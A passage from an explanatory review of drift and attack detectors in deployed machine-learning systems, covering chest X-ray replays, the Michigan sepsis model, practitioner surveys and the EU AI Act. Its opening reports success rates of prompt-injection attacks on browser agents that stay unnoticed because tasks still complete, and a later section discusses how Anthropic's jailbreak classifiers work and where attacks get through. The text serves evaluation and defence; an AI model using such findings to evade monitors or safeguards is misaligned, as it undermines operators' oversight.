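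Adding a detector may also help less than improving the model behind it. Attackers still misled Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 84% of cases with the detector, but misled Claude Sonnet 5 in 31% of the same number of cases without a separate detector. Chen and colleagues did not test Sonnet 5 with BrowseSafe-Guard, so it isn't known how well the two would work together.

Users can't be relied on to notice these attacks either. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector, the agent also completed the user's task. A user who received the expected answer would have had little reason to look for an unwanted message or an altered file. Requiring the user's approval before the agent sends or changes anything would address this more directly than adding another detector, but it would make the agent slower to use.

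BrowseSafe-Guard delays attackers, but it also makes some ordinary tasks fail. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an attacker who makes up to 64 attempts. Among a million tasks, the detector would reduce successful attacks from about 935 to 842 and cause about 66,000 ordinary tasks to fail. Few operators would accept that unless a successful attack were extremely harmful. In tests with fixed injections, raising the detector's threshold reduced false alarms on pages in the same format from 7.4% to 0.88%, and the detector still caught about 84% of injections. Chen and colleagues report no adaptive test at that higher threshold, where attackers would probably need fewer attempts.

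## Evidence from deployed systems and the people who run them

In the experiments described so far, researchers arranged most of the drifts and attacks themselves. Evidence about detectors in practice comes from replays of past data, reports from live operation, and surveys or workshops with the people who run these systems. In a replay, researchers run a detector over old data as if the data were arriving live. This tests the detector on real changes, but nobody has to act on the alarms, and the researchers often already know what they hope to find. Reports from live operation show how much work the alarms cause and what staff do in response, but rarely how many drifts or attacks went unnoticed. Surveys and workshops can show how common a practice or complaint is, but not how well any detector works.

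### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A model checked each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers tracked the model's AUROC and compared it with the results of three drift detectors that need no labels. One detector used an autoencoder to reduce each image to 512 numbers, one used the model's 14 predictions (black-box shift detection), and one combined the two. All three applied an MMD test.

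The drift test for the arrival of COVID-19 compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between the two. The AUROC hardly changed, but the combined detector found drift when the disease arrived and again when the first wave ended, each time with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable with this design, because a 30-day window that ends a week into the pandemic still contains mostly ordinary images.

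The result shows that a label-free detector can find a large natural drift in real images, but a single event isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. Radiologists had also already noticed the change. X-rays with the typical signs of COVID-19 became common within weeks, while patients with other illnesses stayed away. The researchers didn't correct for repeated testing, so some low p-values in quieter months could be due to chance.

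Smaller changes were much harder to detect. Kore and colleagues simulated them by replacing 5% to 50% of a 4,000-image sample with images from one group of patients. The table shows how many images they had to replace before the combined detector found the drift. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Group added | Usual share of patients | Images replaced | New share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
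| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Aged 65 or over | 62% | 30% | 73% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |

Kore and colleagues could not explain these differences. They may be partly because replacing 5% of the images with images from one group raises that group's share more if the group is rare, since fewer of the removed images already belonged to it. Replacing 5% raises the share of young patients by 4.7 percentage points but would raise that of older patients by only 1.9. MMD also depends on how different the images look, and the X-rays of young adults may be more distinctive. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the detectors found an increase in inpatients more easily than an increase in outpatients, who are rarer.

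Sample size mattered just as much. When the researchers replaced some of the images with X-rays of men, the detector found the drift only with a sample of 4,000 images and 40% of them replaced. If half of the patients are normally men, that replacement raises their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. The hospital group produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, but a clinic that takes ten a day would need more than a year to collect as many.

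### Why accuracy can stay stable while inputs drift

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect drift in its inputs. If the model works equally well for young and old patients, its accuracy stays the same when the proportion of old patients changes. Averaging can also hide a real loss. If the AUROC for one of 14 findings falls from 0.85 to 0.71, the average falls by only 0.01. In the simulated drifts, scores for individual findings responded more strongly than the averages, but they were also much noisier.

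An operator could argue that drift needs no response unless accuracy falls, and Kore and colleagues partly agree. They see no safety benefit in a separate drift detector if correct labels arrive quickly and can be trusted, although a detector may help explain a change in performance. They recommend a detector when labels are late, when staff label only a sample, or when a program produces the labels. In their study, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists write could make the labels less accurate.

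A labelled sample can mislead if it no longer represents the patients. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that used to be the patient mix. The measured error rate is 9%. If 90% of the patients are now women, the real rate is 19%, but the monthly check still gives 9%. A detector that monitored only the patients' sex would expose the problem.

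### A replay at two British hospital trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, installed a monitoring platform at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service. They ran two commercial AI products on 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. The platform analysed the images locally and shared only summary results. On average, a result appeared on the dashboard 20 seconds after the image arrived, so continuous monitoring seems technically feasible. The usefulness of the alarms is harder to judge from this study. Some of its authors work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

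The first detector measured how far each image lay from the average, much as the Mahalanobis detector does. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust, and most of those had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. But Luis and colleagues calculated the threshold from the same images so that slightly under a tenth would exceed it, which means the detector would have flagged about as many in a collection with no quality problems. They also don't report how many of the unflagged images had the same problems, so the study gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

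The second detector applied a version of CUSUM to the products' outputs, adjusted for each patient's age and sex. For each finding, it checked whether the odds of the product reporting that finding had doubled or halved. If a product normally reports a finding in 10% of images, doubling the odds raises that to 18%. The detector raised three alarms for one product and one for the other.

Those four alarms may all be false. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, then counting both directions there would be 80 charts and an average of four false alarms. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. The many charts that raised no alarm are also weak evidence, because the replay contained no known drift that the detector could have missed.

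The platform also tracked how often eight staff members accepted the products' findings. At the second trust, acceptance rose from about 70% to just over 80% in ten sessions, although no individual's CUSUM chart crossed its limit. The staff might have come to rely too much on the AI, or learned when to trust it. Without the correct diagnoses, it's impossible to tell which.

The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to retrieve the second trust's data too late, so they have no results from the first two detectors there. A hospital that investigated a drift alarm after five weeks would also have found the raw data gone.

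### The sepsis model in Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, made the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to false alerts caused by the pandemic. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers from COVID-19. This was concept drift combined with a change in the mix of patients.

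No published account reports that a drift detector found the problem. Nurses noticed it and, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reported alerts at "levels that felt untenable". The hospital's clinical AI committee then decided to stop using the model. Other hospitals may have had similar problems that went unreported.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table gives daily figures for patients and alerts across the 24 hospitals combined, with dates measured from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

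| Start of week | Patients | Alerts | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

The share rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who would probably not have caused alerts. This alone would have raised the share from 9.4% to 14.4% if the number of alerts had stayed at 953. The rest of the increase came from a 43% rise in the number of alerts over six weeks.

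The model's accuracy during this period is unknown. Wong and colleagues did not measure it, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker, so more alerts may have been justified. The claim by Finlayson and colleagues that the alerts were false therefore depends on the judgment of the hospital's staff. Switching the model off could have been right even if the alerts were correct, because overworked nurses may be unable to act on them.

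A simple drift detector could have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It left that range in the week that began seven days after the first case, when the number of alerts was still normal, and rose to 15% a week later. Michigan paused the model between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A single hospital would have needed longer than the combined group to detect the change, because among 400 patients the daily share varies by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, but the rise to 15% would have been easy to detect. This calculation benefits from hindsight, and the detector would have shown only that the share had changed, at a time when everyone in the hospital already knew about the pandemic.

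### Other reports from live operation

Many harmful changes have less dramatic causes. Finlayson and colleagues list new scanners, new diagnostic codes and updates to records software that redefine a variable. Detectors that monitor single features should find many of these changes easily, since switching a laboratory value to a different unit changes its whole distribution. The letter also cites Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and failed to capture the swine flu epidemic.

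Few organisations publish what happens after they install a drift detector. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), who also found few reports of practical experience, describe in *State of the AI* how the Mayo Clinic monitors radiology algorithms. The US hospital group has put 17 of its own algorithms into clinical use since 2019. Luis and colleagues cite only the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the laboratory company Unilabs as recent examples from radiology. Their summaries cover what these organisations monitor, such as failures, drift and user feedback, but include no detection or false-positive rates.

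Accounts from banks are even harder to find, although the PSI is common in credit scoring. eBay's description of its early false alarms is a rare account from an online platform. Accounts may be scarce because the detectors work well enough to be unremarkable, because operators ignore them, or because companies don't want to publicise their failures, but the available evidence doesn't show which.

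### False alarms in live traffic to a language model

Anthropic uses classifiers to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks, a form of manipulation. In automated tests reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In live traffic, the available figure is the share of exchanges that the system refuses, not the jailbreak success rate.

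*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the original system refused 0.38% of live traffic and needed 23% more computing power. The successor described in the paper refuses 0.05%. The refusal rate includes justified refusals, so the false-positive rate must be somewhat lower. For comparison, Liu tested prompt-injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, though on a different task.

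Most refusals could still be false because of the base-rate effect. If 100 of every million inputs were attacks, as in the earlier example, at least 97% of the old system's refusals and at least 80% of the new system's would be false. Anthropic does not say how common real attacks are, so the true percentages could be much lower.

The two accounts of the original system can both be true. Anthropic first reported that the system did not refuse significantly more live traffic than an unprotected model, but according to the later paper, its refusal rate and the computing power it needed limited its use. In a sample of 3,000 conversations, 0.38% is about 11 refusals, which may be too few to distinguish from chance. A service with a million conversations a day would have 3,800 refusals a day.

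Part of the improvement comes from using two classifiers in sequence. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which one classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that uses more compute checks only the exchanges the first flags. The first can then raise more false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal. For example, if the first flags 5% of exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the system refuses 0.05% of traffic and runs the second classifier on only 5% of it. But an attack gets through if either classifier misses it. If each catches 95% of attacks independently, the two together catch about 90%.

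The more accurate classifier reads the user's request and the model's answer together. In tests by human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation, so Anthropic added the first stage, which uses less.

These are the developer's own figures, and missed attacks can't be counted from live traffic because successful attackers have no reason to report them. Anthropic's researchers looked for such attacks and found two classes that the original system was vulnerable to. People also spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the new system. This is stronger evidence than a test with fixed attacks alone, though an independent measurement on live traffic would be more convincing.

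### What practitioners report

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of engineers who run machine-learning systems, the most commonly discussed problem with monitoring was false alarms, meaning alerts raised while a model was working adequately. Nine of the engineers described alerts on every feature and every prediction, which multiplies false alarms, as the earlier example with 14 features showed.

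The engineers told the interviewers that too many false alarms led people to silence alerts, which could hide a real loss of accuracy. New team members dreaded their on-call shifts, when they were responsible for the system for one or two weeks. One engineer's company was building another model to reduce the number of alerts. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), found that on-call engineers investigate only a fraction of data-quality alerts.

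False alarms can also make predictions worse. According to the 2022 version, they lead teams to maintain extra model versions or simple rules as fallbacks, which may be less accurate than the main model. If so, an operator who switches after every alarm would lose accuracy with each false one.

Interviews with a few engineers can explain how a problem arises, but not how common it is. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners around the world, who also reported extra work, alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds. The two studies agree, which makes the complaints credible. But neither measured what share of alarms were false, and engineers may remember useless alarms better than useful ones.

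Published solutions have not removed these difficulties. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and other sources, found 15 sources that report problems with alert quality or threshold choice and 19 that offer ways to address them. For measuring drift and distinguishing it from other changes, it found nine that report problems and 18 that offer solutions. The review still lists basic tasks as unfinished, such as separating real drift from seasonal changes, avoiding excessive sensitivity in large samples, and linking drift to its effect on the model or the business.

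It is also unclear how many organisations monitor their models. A widely quoted figure of 48% comes from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, which covered whether organisations monitor AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. The company Pacific AI paid for the survey. It had 351 participants recruited through newsletters (including Pacific AI's own), industry partners and online advertising, so the sample probably doesn't represent organisations in general.

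Because of the question's wording, the survey also doesn't show that half of all running systems lack monitoring. Only 30% of the organisations had a generative AI system in use, and many others were still evaluating or experimenting, so some of those that don't monitor may have had nothing to monitor. Gradient Flow also gives two different figures for small companies, 9% in its list of key findings and 29% in its conclusion.

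Another survey from the same year had a more favourable result. TechTarget's *AI governance gaps slow deployment despite rising investments* (2025) reports that 30% of more than 300 practitioners lacked formal drift monitoring, which suggests that up to 70% had it. The two surveys differed in their respondents and questions, and a "yes" in either could mean anything from a carefully tested detector to an unused dashboard.

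### Missing standards and legal duties

NIST's 2026 report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier to monitoring, and most of what it records about this is open questions. One participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. These questions are about how to choose a reference sample and a threshold, which decades of statistical research have not made routine.

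Participants also lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Some did not know which commercial tools existed or whether anyone had assessed them. Standards may be hard to write because the right measurements depend on the use. One participant complained that metrics are calculated differently for every use, which makes it difficult to build a common platform. Rao and colleagues report a suggestion that relevant methods may already exist in research that describes the problem in other terms. One example is CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use such methods for medical AI.

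The workshops are useful evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they don't show how common each difficulty is. NIST chose many of the participants for their expertise, took notes instead of recording the sessions, and focused on generative AI. A bank with a long-established credit model might have fewer of these problems.

The European Union's AI Act will make part of this work a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk,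 such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
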